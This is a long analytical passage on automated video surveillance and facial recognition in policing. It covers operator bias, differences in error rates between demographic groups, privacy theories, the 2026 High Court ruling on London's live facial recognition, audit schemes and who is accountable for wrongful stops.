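Planted alerts could keep operators checking without that last drawback. Airport X-ray software already inserts a fake weapon into the image of a real bag, and the screener learns afterwards that it was a test. A control room could plant false alerts to catch operators who approve everything, and stage incidents to catch those who look only at alerts.

In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (2008), Bahner, Hüper and Manzey tested a related idea on 24 people who used an automated aid to diagnose faults. Those who had experienced the aid's failures during training checked its later advice more thoroughly, though not always thoroughly enough. The result is encouraging, but the study was small and examined training rather than tests during everyday work.

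The planted alerts would have to resemble the software's real mistakes. For facial recognition, that means using pairs of lookalikes, because operators could reject an obvious mismatch without learning to be careful. The force would also have to reveal the test before officers went to stop anyone. If operators approved 40 out of 100 planted false alerts, the force would know that its reviewers were missing about two in five errors of that kind.

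## Does automation reduce prejudice in who is watched?

An operator with more cameras than anyone can watch has to choose whom to look at. The most detailed evidence on how operators choose is thirty years old. In *CCTV and the Social Structuring of Surveillance*, Norris and Armstrong report on 592 hours that observers spent beside 25 operators in three British control rooms in 1995 and 1996. The observers recorded 888 "targeted surveillances", which either involved watching someone for more than a minute or were requested by somebody outside the control room, such as a police officer.

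Of the people the operators singled out, 93% were male, 39% were teenagers and 31% were black. Teenagers made up less than a fifth of the population. Operators watched black people 1.5 to 2.5 times as often as their share of the population would suggest.

Those figures alone don't prove prejudice, because some groups might have behaved more suspiciously than others. The observers therefore noted why each surveillance began. A youth crouching beside a car counted as crime-related, even if he turned out to be tying his shoelaces. If the person had done nothing suspicious and was not a known offender, they wrote "no obvious reason". That was the entry for 65% of the teenagers but only 21% of people over 30, and for 68% of black people but 35% of white people. (*Unblinking Eyes* misreports the 65% as teenagers' share of everyone watched for no obvious reason. Norris and Armstrong's other figures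 put that share at about 57%.)

In one case, two operators saw a young black man and a friend exchange a piece of paper and a high-five, and suspected a drug deal. They followed the man to a clothes shop and trained a camera on the door in case he ran out with stolen goods. When they zoomed in, they saw that he worked there.

The operators' assumptions also affected whom they protected. In nearly 600 hours, they watched only one woman for her own safety, as she walked to and from a cash machine.

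### How far can we trust the study?

The 888 surveillances led to 45 police deployments and 12 incidents in which police arrested someone. Black people made up 32% of those watched but 9% of those arrested, and Norris and Armstrong conclude that the arrests did not justify the attention. The small number of people arrested weakens this comparison. The published percentages fit a total of 11 or 22 arrested people, so 9% probably means one or two people.

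Arrests also varied by site. At the Inner City site, a police officer had told operators to make black youths their priority. Norris (1997) reports in *Surveillance, Order and Social Control* that this site produced no arrests, and attributes the differences between sites to how closely each control room worked with the police. Black people's low share of arrests may therefore partly reflect where operators were watching them. The "no obvious reason" figures are better evidence of prejudice because they don't depend on what the police did next.

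Macnish has other doubts about the study. It covered three control rooms out of hundreds, and all three watched public streets, whereas private companies own most British cameras. CCTV has since expanded enormously, and operators may have become more professional. Macnish also points out that much of the problem lay in operators' relationship with the local police.

Later research has done little to settle the matter. McCahill studied two shopping malls and found that 88% of the people targeted were in their teens or twenties, close to the 85% in Norris and Armstrong's street systems, which suggests the focus on the young was not limited to council cameras. But most control-room studies date from 1990 to 2005, as Baillie notes in *Behind the Camera* (2019). In *Proactive monitoring and operator discretion* (2023), Piza and Moton observed operators in Newark, New Jersey, and found that the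 operator's rank and gender, the type of area, and whether the target was already a suspect all influenced decisions. Who is on duty evidently still makes a difference, but we can't tell from this whether operators still single out the same groups.

### When does profiling miss people, and when does it burden them?

Macnish asks when knowing for certain how much teenagers shoplift would justify operators in watching only teenagers. He distinguishes four cases, according to whether all teenagers shoplift and whether anyone else does. To isolate the question, he assumes that the surveillance catches every shoplifter it watches.

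If all teenagers shoplift and nobody else does, watching only teenagers misses no shoplifters and burdens no innocent people. For two of the other cases, Macnish invents pairs of cities, each with 10,000 people, of whom 2,000 are teenagers. In Cleptopolis, all the teenagers and some other people shoplift. In Diebesstadt, some of the teenagers shoplift and nobody else does. The last row of the table adds a city for the remaining case, in which some teenagers and some other people shoplift. Macnish gives no numbers for this case, although it is the only one that occurs in reality.

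| City | Teenage shoplifters | Other shoplifters | Shoplifters missed | Innocent teenagers watched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleptopolis I | 2,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 | 0 |
| Cleptopolis II | 2,000 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Diebesstadt I | 1,100 | 0 | 0 | 900 |
| Diebesstadt II | 1,999 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A more realistic city | 200 | 400 | 400 | 1,800 |

In the realistic city, teenagers are twice as likely to shoplift as other people (10% against 5%). But watching only teenagers misses two-thirds of the shoplifters, and nine in ten of the teenagers watched are innocent. A group's higher rate of offending is therefore a poor reason to concentrate surveillance on it when most of its members are innocent and it includes only a minority of offenders.

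Macnish concludes that we should presume against profiling a group unless a "significant majority" of its members deserve surveillance, the benefits outweigh the wrongs, and the surveillance is effective and warranted. It is unclear, as Macnish admits, how large that majority must be, but almost no real group would qualify on any reading.

Watching for suspicious behaviour instead can still be prejudiced, because behaviour can stand in for membership of a group. The operators Norris and Armstrong studied distrusted anyone with a hood up, even on a bitterly cold night. They also believed they could recognise a delinquent's walk, which they described both as "head up, back straight" and as "chin down, head down".

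#### How profiling seems to confirm itself

Suppose operators in the realistic city watch 800 teenagers and 800 other people, picked at random within each group. They catch 80 teenage shoplifters and 40 others. Two-thirds of the people they catch are teenagers, although teenagers make up only a third of the city's shoplifters. If managers plan next year's surveillance from those arrests, they will direct even more of it at teenagers, so teenagers will make up an even larger share of arrests and older shoplifters will be noticed less and less.

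Norris and Armstrong describe the same circularity in crime statistics. They cite research in which young people reported their own offences, and these reports did not show the racial and class differences found in the official figures.

This problem can be avoided by calculating the percentage of people watched in each group who were offenders. In this example the rates are 10% and 5%, which are correct however operators divide their attention between the groups, provided they choose people within each group at random, or at least equally well. There was a similar warning sign in the real control rooms, where teenagers were 39% of the people watched but 18% of those arrested. The numbers were small, but they were no reason to watch teenagers more.

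### Are machines impartial?

The philosopher Emrys Westacott, whom Macnish quotes, argues that machines can be fairer than people. A driver's race, sex, class or manner may sway a traffic officer but not a speed camera. This argument is persuasive for speeding because the offence is defined by a speed, which the camera measures directly. Suspicious behaviour has no such numerical definition, so somebody has to decide what the software should count as suspicious.

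Macnish replies that a programmer can be as prejudiced as an operator, and that a programmer's prejudice affects everyone the system watches, not just the people on one operator's screens. The software can also be biased even if the programmer isn't. If it learns what shoplifters look like from footage that operators recorded while following teenagers, it will learn to look for teenagers. In Cleptopolis I, it would catch 40% of the shoplifters and seem to be working well.

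His more detailed example is the bag-detection model by Sochman and Hogg, which infers from people's movements who belongs with whom. Pedestrians average 65 metres a minute in Riyadh and 84 in Canada, and walking speed also varies with age and sex. Germans and Indians differ in how much personal space they keep in dense crowds. If the programmers based the model on middle-aged Western men, the software might not recognise that two people from elsewhere were together. It would then raise an alert when one of them left a bag with the other.

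This shows only that such a bias could arise. Two people who walk slowly together might still be easy to recognise as a pair, and Macnish reports no test of the model on different groups. The burden did fall unevenly in the French Olympic trial, where the software sometimes misidentified homeless people who were sitting still as abandoned objects.

### Whose faces does the software confuse?

Facial recognition allows a better test, because researchers can count its errors for each group. British police can compare a picture of an unknown suspect with about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) tested the database's software with pictures of 401 volunteers and about 180,000 custody photographs. In 3,914 searches, the volunteer was not among the photographs, so any match was false.

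| Person in the search picture | Searches with a false match (threshold 0.8) |
|---|---|
| White | 0.04% |
| Asian | 4.0% |
| Black | 5.5% |
| Black men | 0.4% |
| Black women | 9.9% |

The rate for white people can reflect only one or two false matches, so the exact ratio between the groups is imprecise, but the gap is too large to be chance. False matches harm people whose photographs are in the database, because they may become suspects when they resemble the person in the search picture.

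At a stricter threshold of 0.9, the software made no false matches, which removed the unequal risk to innocent people. But it also missed more genuine matches. When the right person was in the database, it found them in 92% of searches, compared with more than 99% when it applied no threshold. At the 0.9 threshold, the rate was 98% for Asian people, 91% for white people and 87% for black people.

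Other systems have done better. According to POST, an earlier test by the National Physical Laboratory (2023), for which the Metropolitan Police had obtained funding, found no difference in performance between population groups. The laboratory has also tested Apollo 4, a live facial recognition program. Science & Technology in Policing's *Fairness and Accuracy of Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition Algorithm* reports no statistically significant differences at the two higher of the three thresholds it considered. But Singal (2026), in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*, finds that the latest results from NIST, the American standards institute, still show gaps between groups. Whether facial recognition performs equally well across groups therefore depends on the product, the version and the threshold.

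#### Eight out of ten

Eight of the ten people whom London's live cameras wrongly flagged in a year were black. The Metropolitan Police replied that this was a "very small sample size" and that the imbalance was not statistically significant, the BBC reports.

Ten cases can still be informative, but only if we know the racial mix of the people who walked past. If half of them were black and the system treated everyone alike, at least eight of the ten false alerts would involve black people about one time in 18. If a quarter were black, this would happen about one time in 2,400.

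Even a result clearly not due to chance would not prove that the software was at fault. A false alert occurs only when a passer-by resembles somebody on the watchlist. If many people on the list are black, black passers-by will have more potential lookalikes, and software that is equally accurate for everyone could still flag them more often.

### Who chooses the streets and the list?

People decide where to put the cameras and whose faces to look for, and if those choices are biased, even accurate software will carry them out. Garbett (2026) examined these choices in *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London*. Garbett is a Green member of the London Assembly who wants the police to stop using the technology. Of the 231 deployments in 2025, 145 (63%) were in wards where the white share of residents was below the London average.

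This figure needs a comparison that Garbett doesn't make, such as the share of London's high-crime shopping streets that are in those wards. A ward's residents are also an imperfect guide to who walks past. Westminster, for example, has had the most deployments of any borough, and many of the people on its streets live elsewhere.

The force usually justifies a deployment on the ground that the place is a "hotspot", where the crime rate, or its rise, is in the top quarter for the area. Officers may base that judgement on crime data, intelligence or their own "operational experience as to future criminality". Garbett says the force told her that arrests made with facial recognition do not count towards the crime rate. If so, those arrests can't directly justify sending the cameras back to the same street. But recorded crime still depends partly on where the police already look, and officers'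 experience comes from the same places.

Any bias in earlier policing also carries over into the watchlists, because they include people wanted by the courts and people under court orders. The lists include an average of 105 children each, according to figures Garbett cites from the journalists at Liberty Investigates. Each extra face on a list increases the chance that an innocent passer-by will be falsely matched, and at one deployment in July 2024 the list held nearly 50 faces for every face the cameras scanned.

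Police inspectors found that the national database still held custody photographs that forces should have deleted, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026). The people in those photographs can therefore still turn up as suspects.

### Is biased code easier to correct than biased staff?

Macnish suggests that automation may reduce prejudice in who is watched, because one change to the code can remove a prejudice from the whole system overnight, whereas managers have to retrain operators one by one. The Police National Database has since provided a test of this claim.

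Wilding and Boffey, citing internal documents, report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs learned in September 2024 that the software was biased. The chiefs' national council ordered a higher match threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. A month later, it reversed the decision because forces complained of getting fewer leads. The share of searches that produced a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%.

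The correction was as easy to make as Macnish expected, but it was also easy to undo. The fall in matches shows how many leads the police lost, but not how many of those would have led to the right person. Some probably would have, since pictures from real investigations are often worse than those used in laboratory tests, and a strict threshold rejects more true matches when the picture is poor. Without knowing how many correct leads were lost, nobody can say what the police gained by undoing the correction, which exposed black and Asian people to more false matches.

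Better software was also available, as the database was using a version from 2020 that the manufacturer had since updated several times, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. Outsiders could not press for a change because they didn't know about the problem. In the Information Commissioner's Office's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the regulator complained that nobody had told it about the bias until late November 2025, despite regular meetings. By then the government had bought a replacement that, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), can run at settings with no significant difference between groups. But in November 2026 inspectors reported that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.

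The episode also weakens another of Macnish's arguments for software, that unintended prejudice is less insulting than deliberate prejudice. That may be true while nobody knows about the prejudice, but police chiefs who knew about the unequal errors and still went back to the old threshold had chosen to impose them.

Human bias is also not always hard to change. At Inner City, the focus on black youths came partly from an instruction, and another instruction could have ended it. Some evidence also comes from street policing. *A comparison of Project Servator and routine stop and search outcomes* examined searches in the City of London by officers in Servator, a scheme that trains them to spot suspicious behaviour. Among searches based on behaviour alone, the odds of a positive outcome were 3.7 times as high under Servator as in routine policing. Black people made up 15% of those searched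 under Servator and about 22% of those searched routinely. The officers may have worked in different places and at different times, so training may not explain the whole difference.

### What if the reviewer shares the bias?

Macnish sees three possibilities in a partly automated system. The operator may notice the software's prejudice and report it, may share it and so never notice, or may override a correct alert because of a different prejudice. For the third, Macnish imagines an operator in Cleptopolis who dismisses an alert about a middle-aged shoplifter because "only teenagers do that sort of thing".

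The Home Office relies on the first possibility. It says that a trained user and an investigator must both look at every possible match and seek other evidence, and that this protects the public from the bias. But Bot Mutiny reports that the inspectors found some investigators did not know they needed other evidence. POST links the database's type of facial recognition to the wrongful arrest of an Asian man in January 2026.

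A reviewer who rejects most of the software's false alerts can still leave the inequality between groups as it was. Suppose 10,000 innocent people from each of two groups, A and B, walk past a camera, and the software wrongly flags ten from group A and 40 from group B. A reviewer who rejects 90% of the false alerts in both groups prevents 45 of the 50 wrongful stops, but police still stop four people from group B for every one from group A. To make the numbers equal, the reviewer would have to reject 97.5% of the false alerts about group B, and so be more accurate on the group where the software makes more mistakes. If the reviewer also makes more mistakes on group B and rejects only 60% of its false alerts, police will stop 16 people from group B for every one from group A.

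A reviewer who handles one alert at a time would also struggle to notice such a pattern. With ten false alerts a year across London, an officer might see one or none. For the national database, only a laboratory test with thousands of searches revealed the gap. A police force that wants its reviewers to correct the software's bias would have to record the false alerts they reject and the ones they miss, and compare the totals for each group.

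## Is being watched by a machine less intrusive?

Nearly everyone who passes a surveillance camera is innocent and never sets off an alert. For them, the question is whether being watched is itself harmful, and whether it matters that a machine is doing it.

### The operator who knows you

In *Unblinking Eyes*, Macnish imagines John, a CCTV operator who sees his former girlfriend Jessica go into a shop that sells lingerie and sex toys. If John had been standing in the street, Jessica could have spotted him and come back another day, but she cannot see him in a control room. Clive Norris suggested to Macnish that councils could display photographs of the operators in the streets they watch.

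An automated camera may film Jessica as it sweeps the street, but it won't follow her out of personal interest, and probably nobody will ever look at the recording. In a partly automated system, her privacy depends on what John can see. If he is blinkered, he sees her only if the software flags her. If he is unblinkered, he can still follow her, and he may feel freer to do so if he trusts the software to catch the thieves.

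London's live facial recognition restricts its operators more than most systems do. According to *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (Holgate and Farbey, 2026), the software blurs the face of anyone who has not set off an alert, even on the live footage. It also immediately deletes the template, a set of numbers describing the facial features, that it made of each unmatched face. An operator might still recognise a passer-by's coat or walk, but would have to know the person well.

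### Has anyone lost privacy if nobody looks?

Suppose a camera scans Jessica's face, compares it with a watchlist and deletes the result before anyone sees it. On an access theory of privacy, she has lost none, because she loses privacy only when somebody learns something about her. On a control theory, she loses privacy when she can no longer decide who learns things about her.

Judith Jarvis Thomson gave an early argument against control theories of privacy in *The Right to Privacy* (1975). A neighbour invents a device that can see through walls. The people next door have lost control over whether he sees them at home, but he does not violate their right to privacy until he points the device at their house. Macnish uses a more ordinary example in *Government Surveillance and Why Defining Privacy Matters in a Post-Snowden World* (2018). A man leaves his diary in a café and returns to find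 it with a stranger, who has not opened it. He lost control of the diary, but his privacy was not reduced. Macnish argues that the same is true when intelligence agencies collect people's communications without reading them. The collection may be wrong, for example because somebody might read them later, but it does not by itself reduce anyone's privacy.

The case for control starts from why people value privacy. In *Privacy* (1968), Charles Fried observed that it would be odd to congratulate a man alone on a desert island on his privacy, even though nobody knows what he is doing. Fried thought privacy matters because people choose what to reveal and to whom, and build friendship and love partly through those choices. Jessica may be happy for her friends to know where she shops, but not want John to know. If John's employer decides who can watch her, she has lost that choice whether or not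 John is looking.

W. A. Parent rejected the view that privacy is control in his 1983 paper *Privacy, Morality, and the Law*, although the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists him as a control theorist. He argued that someone who freely tells everybody everything is exercising control but has no privacy left. He defined privacy as the condition of other people not having undocumented personal knowledge about you.

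Control theorists have an answer to the diary case. In *A Defense of Privacy as Control* (2021), Leonhard Menges argues that having privacy means being the right kind of source of whatever personal information flows to others. On this view, the diary's owner kept his privacy because nothing flowed from the closed diary. This brings the two theories much closer together. The remaining dispute is whether information has reached anybody when only a machine has processed it.

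The more automated surveillance becomes, the less convincing it is to call a machine less intrusive than a human watcher, even if deleting the information at once makes it seem so. If software at a shop door recognises a shopper and keeps the door locked, nobody has learned anything about her, but the system has still used her face to exclude her. Macnish (2022), discussing whether surveillance can be harmless, considers an alien who watches from light years away and cannot affect our lives. A fully automated camera is nearly the opposite, since it has no interest in anyone but may be able to fine them or shut them out.

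### When watching becomes cheap

John's case compares one operator with one machine. Across a whole city, automation can intrude more than people ever did, because it removes a practical limit on surveillance. Following one person used to take up another person's time, so the police had to choose whom to follow.

The US Supreme Court considered this in *United States v. Jones* (2012), in which police had tracked a suspect's car by GPS for 28 days. Justice Samuel Alito observed that before computers, the greatest protections of privacy were practical ones, because long surveillance was difficult and expensive. Kevin Bankston and Ashkan Soltani estimated in *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance* (2014) that following a suspect with a team of cars costs about $275 an hour, while using a GPS device for 28 days costs about 36 cents an hour. Watching a suspect round the clock for 28 days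 would therefore cost about $185,000 by car and $240 by GPS.

Camera surveillance has changed in a similar way. The operators whom Norris and Armstrong observed in the 1990s singled out about three people every two hours. The facial recognition cameras in Croydon scanned roughly 4,700 people an hour. A scan that takes a fraction of a second intrudes much less than an operator who follows someone down the street on camera, but the facial recognition cameras scan almost everyone who walks past.

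In June 2026, the Metropolitan Police announced dozens of fixed, remotely monitored facial recognition cameras for central London, which will scan hundreds of thousands of faces a day, according to *Liberty slams Met on facial recognition* (Foot, 2026). The human rights group Liberty asked the force to pause until Parliament had passed a law on the technology. IBTimes UK's *Met Police Pushes Ahead With Facial Recognition Rollout Despite Calls for Regulation* (2026) reports that the plan went ahead anyway. In November, the force also began a six-month trial that lets 100 officers identify people on the spot with their mobile devices, according to Privacy International (2026).

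What happens to the data afterwards may matter more than the number of cameras. If a system deletes unmatched faces, John can't use it to find out where Jessica went last Tuesday. But if his control room keeps ordinary footage for a month and has software that can search it, he can upload her photograph and get a list of the places where the cameras recorded her. Although the software has no curiosity about her, a curious operator can use it to learn in a minute what would have taken a whole shift to learn by following her in person.

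Clearview AI is an American company that matches faces against photographs gathered from the internet. It is contesting a fine from the UK's data-protection regulator, partly by arguing that its technology does not monitor behaviour (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*). This argument is plausible for a single search that puts a name to a face, but less so if the results show the same person at several protests over five years.

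A legal limit, such as requiring a warrant before a search, could replace the practical limit that no police force could afford to follow everybody. The practical limit needed no enforcement, but a legal one works only if somebody writes it, checks that people obey it and keeps it in force when it becomes inconvenient.

### What did the High Court decide?

In April 2026, the High Court in London ruled on whether the Metropolitan Police's rules for live facial recognition were good enough. The claimants were Shaun Thompson, whom the cameras had misidentified as his brother, and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch.

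They challenged the policy the force had adopted in September 2024, arguing that it gave officers too much freedom to decide where to use the cameras, why, and whom to look for. According to the High Court's *Press Summary* (2026), they did not argue that live facial recognition is always unlawful, or that the police were using it disproportionately. The European Convention on Human Rights allows the state to interfere with private life, free expression or assembly only under rules clear enough to prevent arbitrary decisions.

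A similar argument had succeeded in 2020, when the Court of Appeal ruled against South Wales Police in a case brought by a man named Bridges. The force's policies did not make clear who could go on a watchlist and set no criteria for where to put the cameras.

The High Court found that London's policy had neither fault and dismissed the claim. The policy allows the cameras in three situations: at hotspots for crime or missing persons, to protect public events or important infrastructure, and where specific intelligence suggests that a wanted person will be present. It sets out who may go on the watchlist in each situation. An authorising officer must also decide that each deployment is proportionate, taking into account, for example, whether a clinic or school is nearby and whether the cameras might deter people from protesting.

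The claimants had relied on Martin Utley, a professor of operational research, who calculated that the hotspot rules would allow cameras in 85% of the force's area, or 62% on a later calculation. The judges refused to admit this evidence. They said it dealt with only one of the policy's rules, and that a power can be broad without being arbitrary. That was a fair answer to the claim before them, but a clear rule can still permit a great deal of surveillance, and nobody had asked the court whether this amount was justified. Page (2026) argues in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* that the narrow framing of the challenge left significant questions unanswered.

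#### How much does a scan count?

The court relied on the earlier case to judge how intrusive a scan is. Merely photographing someone in a public place does not interfere with their right to private life, but extracting biometric data from the photograph does, even if the software discards the data almost at once. The interference is slight, however, because no officer sees the data. Holgate and Farbey added that the police have no interest in the people they scan incidentally. The English test for whether a scan interferes with privacy therefore resembles a control theory, while the test for how much it interferes resembles an access theory.

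In 2020, the Court of Appeal had called the effect on an unmatched passer-by negligible, and said that it did not become weightier because other people were affected too, since this was a matter of "judgment not multiplication". This reasoning makes it hard to argue that cheap surveillance is worrying because a small intrusion on everyone adds up to something that no single person experiences. London's own policy, by contrast, treats a deployment as less likely to be proportionate the more people it affects, and the judges cited this rule in the policy's favour.

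They also reasoned that once a watchlist contains some people the cameras might find, adding more names makes no difference to the rights of innocent people. That is true of the scan itself, but a longer list makes false matches more likely. Thompson's encounter with the police began because his brother was on the list.

The court declined to consider permanent cameras or a link between facial recognition and ordinary CCTV, because that would mean speculating about the future. Two months later, the police announced the fixed cameras for central London. Big Brother Watch's *Facial recognition fight is NOT over* (2026) asked supporters to pay for an appeal.

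### Auditing the people who use the cameras

Yusaku Fujii, a professor at Gunma University in Japan, has proposed a way to police a city where cameras can follow people continuously. He expects such a camera network to be affordable because councils could fit cameras when they replace streetlights, according to Gunma University's *Regulation of AI output*. He thinks the benefits would include finding kidnapped children and elderly people who have wandered off.

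Zorz (2026), in *Who watches the AI watching your street?*, describes a proposed scheme in which each city runs its cameras and AI behind a digital barrier controlled by an independent body called the Recorder. An operator who wants to take anything out must first declare which cameras it comes from, what period it covers and what it will be used for. The Recorder checks the declaration against the legal rules and enters its decision in a log that nobody can secretly alter. It never sees the footage, so it does not add another observer.

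This also means that the Recorder cannot detect a lie. John could say that he was looking for a missing child and take footage of Jessica. Fujii's remedy is the unannounced spot audit, in which somebody compares the operator's declaration with the footage he took. An operator who lied could face administrative penalties, prosecution and public exposure.

Fujii wants the expected cost of misuse to exceed the expected benefit, but sets no fixed rate of audits. Suppose auditors check one release in 50 and always recognise misuse. If a piece of footage is worth £1,000 to a dishonest operator, the penalty would have to be more than £50,000. An operator who misused footage 50 times would have a 64% chance of being caught at least once. John, who looks up Jessica only once, would have a 2% chance, and jealous people may not calculate the odds. Auditors could improve on this by checking a larger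 share of searches for individuals than of releases such as traffic counts.

The scheme has other gaps. An operator who gets around the barrier leaves no record, and the Recorder might become too close to the operators it is supposed to check. The audits also test only whether operators obey the rules, so the scheme could enforce discriminatory rules if a city adopted them.

### Do people mind a machine less?

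The Metropolitan Police says that about 80% of Londoners support its use of live facial recognition. Fujii would not accept this as proof that they are comfortable with it. He counts people as accepting surveillance only if they say they accept it because it has helped them or done them no harm, and have not changed their routes, what they look up, what they say or which gatherings they attend. Someone who approves because the cameras are unavoidable is resigned to them. By this standard, Fujii's own earlier experiment was also inconclusive. It put 11 cameras on streetlight poles in an area of 2,218 households, and residents gave positive opinions, but nobody measured whether their behaviour changed.

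Experiments comparing human and machine monitoring have mostly been about work, and their results are mixed. In *Humans judge, algorithms nudge* (2021), Roshni Raveendhran and Nathanael Fast found that people were more willing to have their behaviour tracked by technology alone than by a person, because they worried less about being judged. Jessica would prefer being watched by a machine to being watched by John for the same reason.

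In *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy and increased resistance* (2024), which reports four experiments with about 1,200 people, Rachel Schlund and Emily Zitek found that monitoring by an algorithm can feel more intrusive than monitoring by a person. In one experiment, participants thought up ideas for a theme park while either a research assistant or a supposed AI monitored them. Both groups received the same message to try harder because they were not producing enough ideas. Those who believed an AI was watching criticised the monitoring more and came up with fewer ideas. In another experiment, people imagined working in a call centre. They felt that an algorithm left them less freedom than a human monitor when the monitoring was meant to evaluate them, but this difference largely disappeared when it was meant to help them improve.

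The machine's purpose may therefore explain much of the disagreement between the two sets of results. People seem to tolerate a machine that gives them information but resent one that judges them. Police use cameras to look for wrongdoers, which makes a police camera more like the second kind. But a passer-by has no task and gets no message from the camera, so we can't learn much from either set of results about how people feel when they are watched on the street.

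Surveillance can also have a chilling effect, where people avoid legitimate activities because they fear the consequences of being seen. In *Chilling Effects* (2016), Jonathon Penney examined visits to 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects related to terrorism. Visits had been rising until June 2013, when newspapers revealed the scale of American internet surveillance. They then dropped suddenly and kept falling. Readers might have stayed away for other reasons, but the timing suggests that some were afraid to read the articles.

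Most of that surveillance was automated, and knowing this evidently did not reassure everyone. Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison, the Panopticon, suggests why. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, prisoners could not see whether the supervisor in the central tower was watching, so Bentham expected them to behave as if he always was, even when the tower was empty. Similarly, a protester who walks past a facial recognition van cannot check that the software has blurred her face and deleted the template. If she doesn't trust the police, knowing that the software has no curiosity about her will not make her feel safer.

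### Distance and discretion

A camera puts distance between the watcher and the person watched. Macnish points out that this distance gives an operator time to think and ask for advice, without the fear that an officer may feel when facing someone violent. Dispatchers in Roseville could catch mistakes by calmly comparing a photograph with a number plate, while officers in other American towns pointed guns at drivers before discovering the same kind of mistake.

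The operator sees only what is on the screen and usually hears nothing, so an argument between friends may look like the start of a fight. The operator may also deliberate for too long when an officer on the spot would have stepped in. An operator who distrusts a group of people but sees them only on a monitor may never have a reason to change their mind. Armed drones raise the same problems with more at stake.

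Automation increases the distance, because software cannot listen to an explanation or decide to be lenient. Macnish's example is a ticket barrier on the London Underground that accepts only a payment card. Getting the card may require a bank account, which may require an address, so a homeless person cannot travel. A member of staff might let him through, but the barrier cannot make an exception. A blinkered operator creates a milder version of this problem, because a person who needs help but is doing nothing suspicious does not appear on the screen.

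Police often use their discretion. In Norris and Armstrong's study, when operators sent officers to an incident, it usually ended with a warning rather than an arrest. A system that penalised every offence it detected would have treated all those people more harshly. It would also have treated them alike, whereas an officer may be quicker to forgive some people than others.

Macnish thinks that the good and bad effects of distance roughly balance, so he favours blinkered systems on grounds of privacy. But the effects fall on different people and arise at different stages. Distance helps someone whom a prejudiced operator would have followed, but harms someone with a good excuse. Prejudice in CCTV does much of its harm when an operator chooses whom to watch, while leniency matters when somebody decides what to do about the person watched. Software could therefore make the initial selection,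 as long as a person hears the suspect's side before anyone imposes a penalty.

This is a reason for partial automation even if people are no more accurate than machines, but it depends on the person being willing to listen. When the cameras picked out Shaun Thompson, the officers threatened to arrest him even though, according to Holgate and Farbey, they themselves doubted that he was the man on their list.

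## Who is accountable when an alert is wrong?

Police stopped Shaun Thompson after London's cameras misidentified him as his brother. Asking who was responsible for the stop could mean any of four things.

Someone causes a wrongful stop if it would not have happened without what they did or failed to do. The officer who put Thompson's brother on the watchlist helped to cause the stop, and so did whoever chose the threshold for a match. Neither is necessarily to blame, because blame requires doing something wrong without a good excuse.

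Being liable means a court can make someone pay for the harm or punish them for it. *The Guilty (Silicon) Mind* (Walker-Munro and Assaad, 2022) separates civil liability, which usually leads to compensation or a court order, from criminal liability, which usually leads to prison. Liability does not always require blame. In many legal systems, an employer has to pay for wrongs its staff commit at work, even if the employer was careful. Someone may also have to explain what happened and what they will do about it. A police chief owes Thompson that explanation even if the chief had never heard of him before the stop.

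### Operator, supervisor, buyer, developer

In manual surveillance, an operator who sends police after an innocent person has usually caused the stop and may deserve blame for it. Supervisors and employers can share the blame. Operators at Norris and Armstrong's Inner City site concentrated on black youths partly because a police officer had told them to. Worcester's council gave one employee up to 100 monitors, so it could hardly blame that employee for missing things. The company that made the cameras is rarely to blame.

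Partial automation involves more people. The developer trains the software, the buyer often sets the threshold, the supervisor decides how many alerts each operator gets, and the operator approves or dismisses them. After a wrongful stop, each can truthfully say that it would not have happened without someone else's mistake.

Under full automation, no operator looks at the individual case. If a Dutch driver is fined for having no insurance when the car is in fact insured, the cause may be an error in the insurance register, combined with an earlier decision not to have anyone review the fines. It is easy to identify who must cancel the fine and explain it, but much harder to decide who deserves blame.

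| | Manual | Partial automation | Full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who causes the error | Operator, sometimes supervisor | Developer, buyer, supervisor and operator in combination | Developer, buyer and whoever keeps the data |
| Who may deserve blame | Operator who ignored evidence, supervisor who gave bad instructions | The same people, a buyer who left no time for checks, a developer who hid known faults | Buyer who did no testing, supervisor who ignored audits, developer who hid known faults |
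| Who usually pays | Operator's employer | Operator's employer, possibly the developer | The authority that uses the system, possibly the developer |
| Who has to explain | Operator and supervisor | Operator and supervisor, with the developer's help | The authority, with the developer's help |

The developer's liability is the least settled. New EU rules on defective products count software as a product and apply to anything put on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person will have to prove that the software was defective and caused the damage, but not that the developer was careless. The rules cover physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm and damage to property, so someone who is wrongly stopped can't claim under them unless the stop causes one of these.

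### Is there a responsibility gap?

Some philosophers think nobody deserves blame for the harm certain machines do. In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias wrote that people are ordinarily responsible for a machine because they can control it and predict what it will do. But a machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory changes its own behaviour, so neither its maker nor its user can predict it. Matthias thought it unjust to blame people for machines over which they "could not have sufficient control" (quoted in Walker-Munro and Assaad). In his view, society would have to give up such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm they do.

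In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about weapons that choose their own targets. The programmers may have warned that the weapon could attack the wrong people. The commander who sends it out does not choose its targets. Punishing the machine makes no sense, because it cannot suffer. Sparrow believes a war is just only if somebody can be held responsible for the deaths in it, so he concludes that using these weapons would be wrong.

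Something like Sparrow's requirement applies to policing too, since a person the police stop by mistake should be able to hold somebody to account. Matthias's responsibility gap is narrower in surveillance than it may seem, because suppliers usually train their software before delivery and leave it unchanged until the next version. Nobody can predict which passer-by the software will wrongly flag, but a police force can measure how many people it wrongly flags, and a force that keeps using it has chosen to accept that number.

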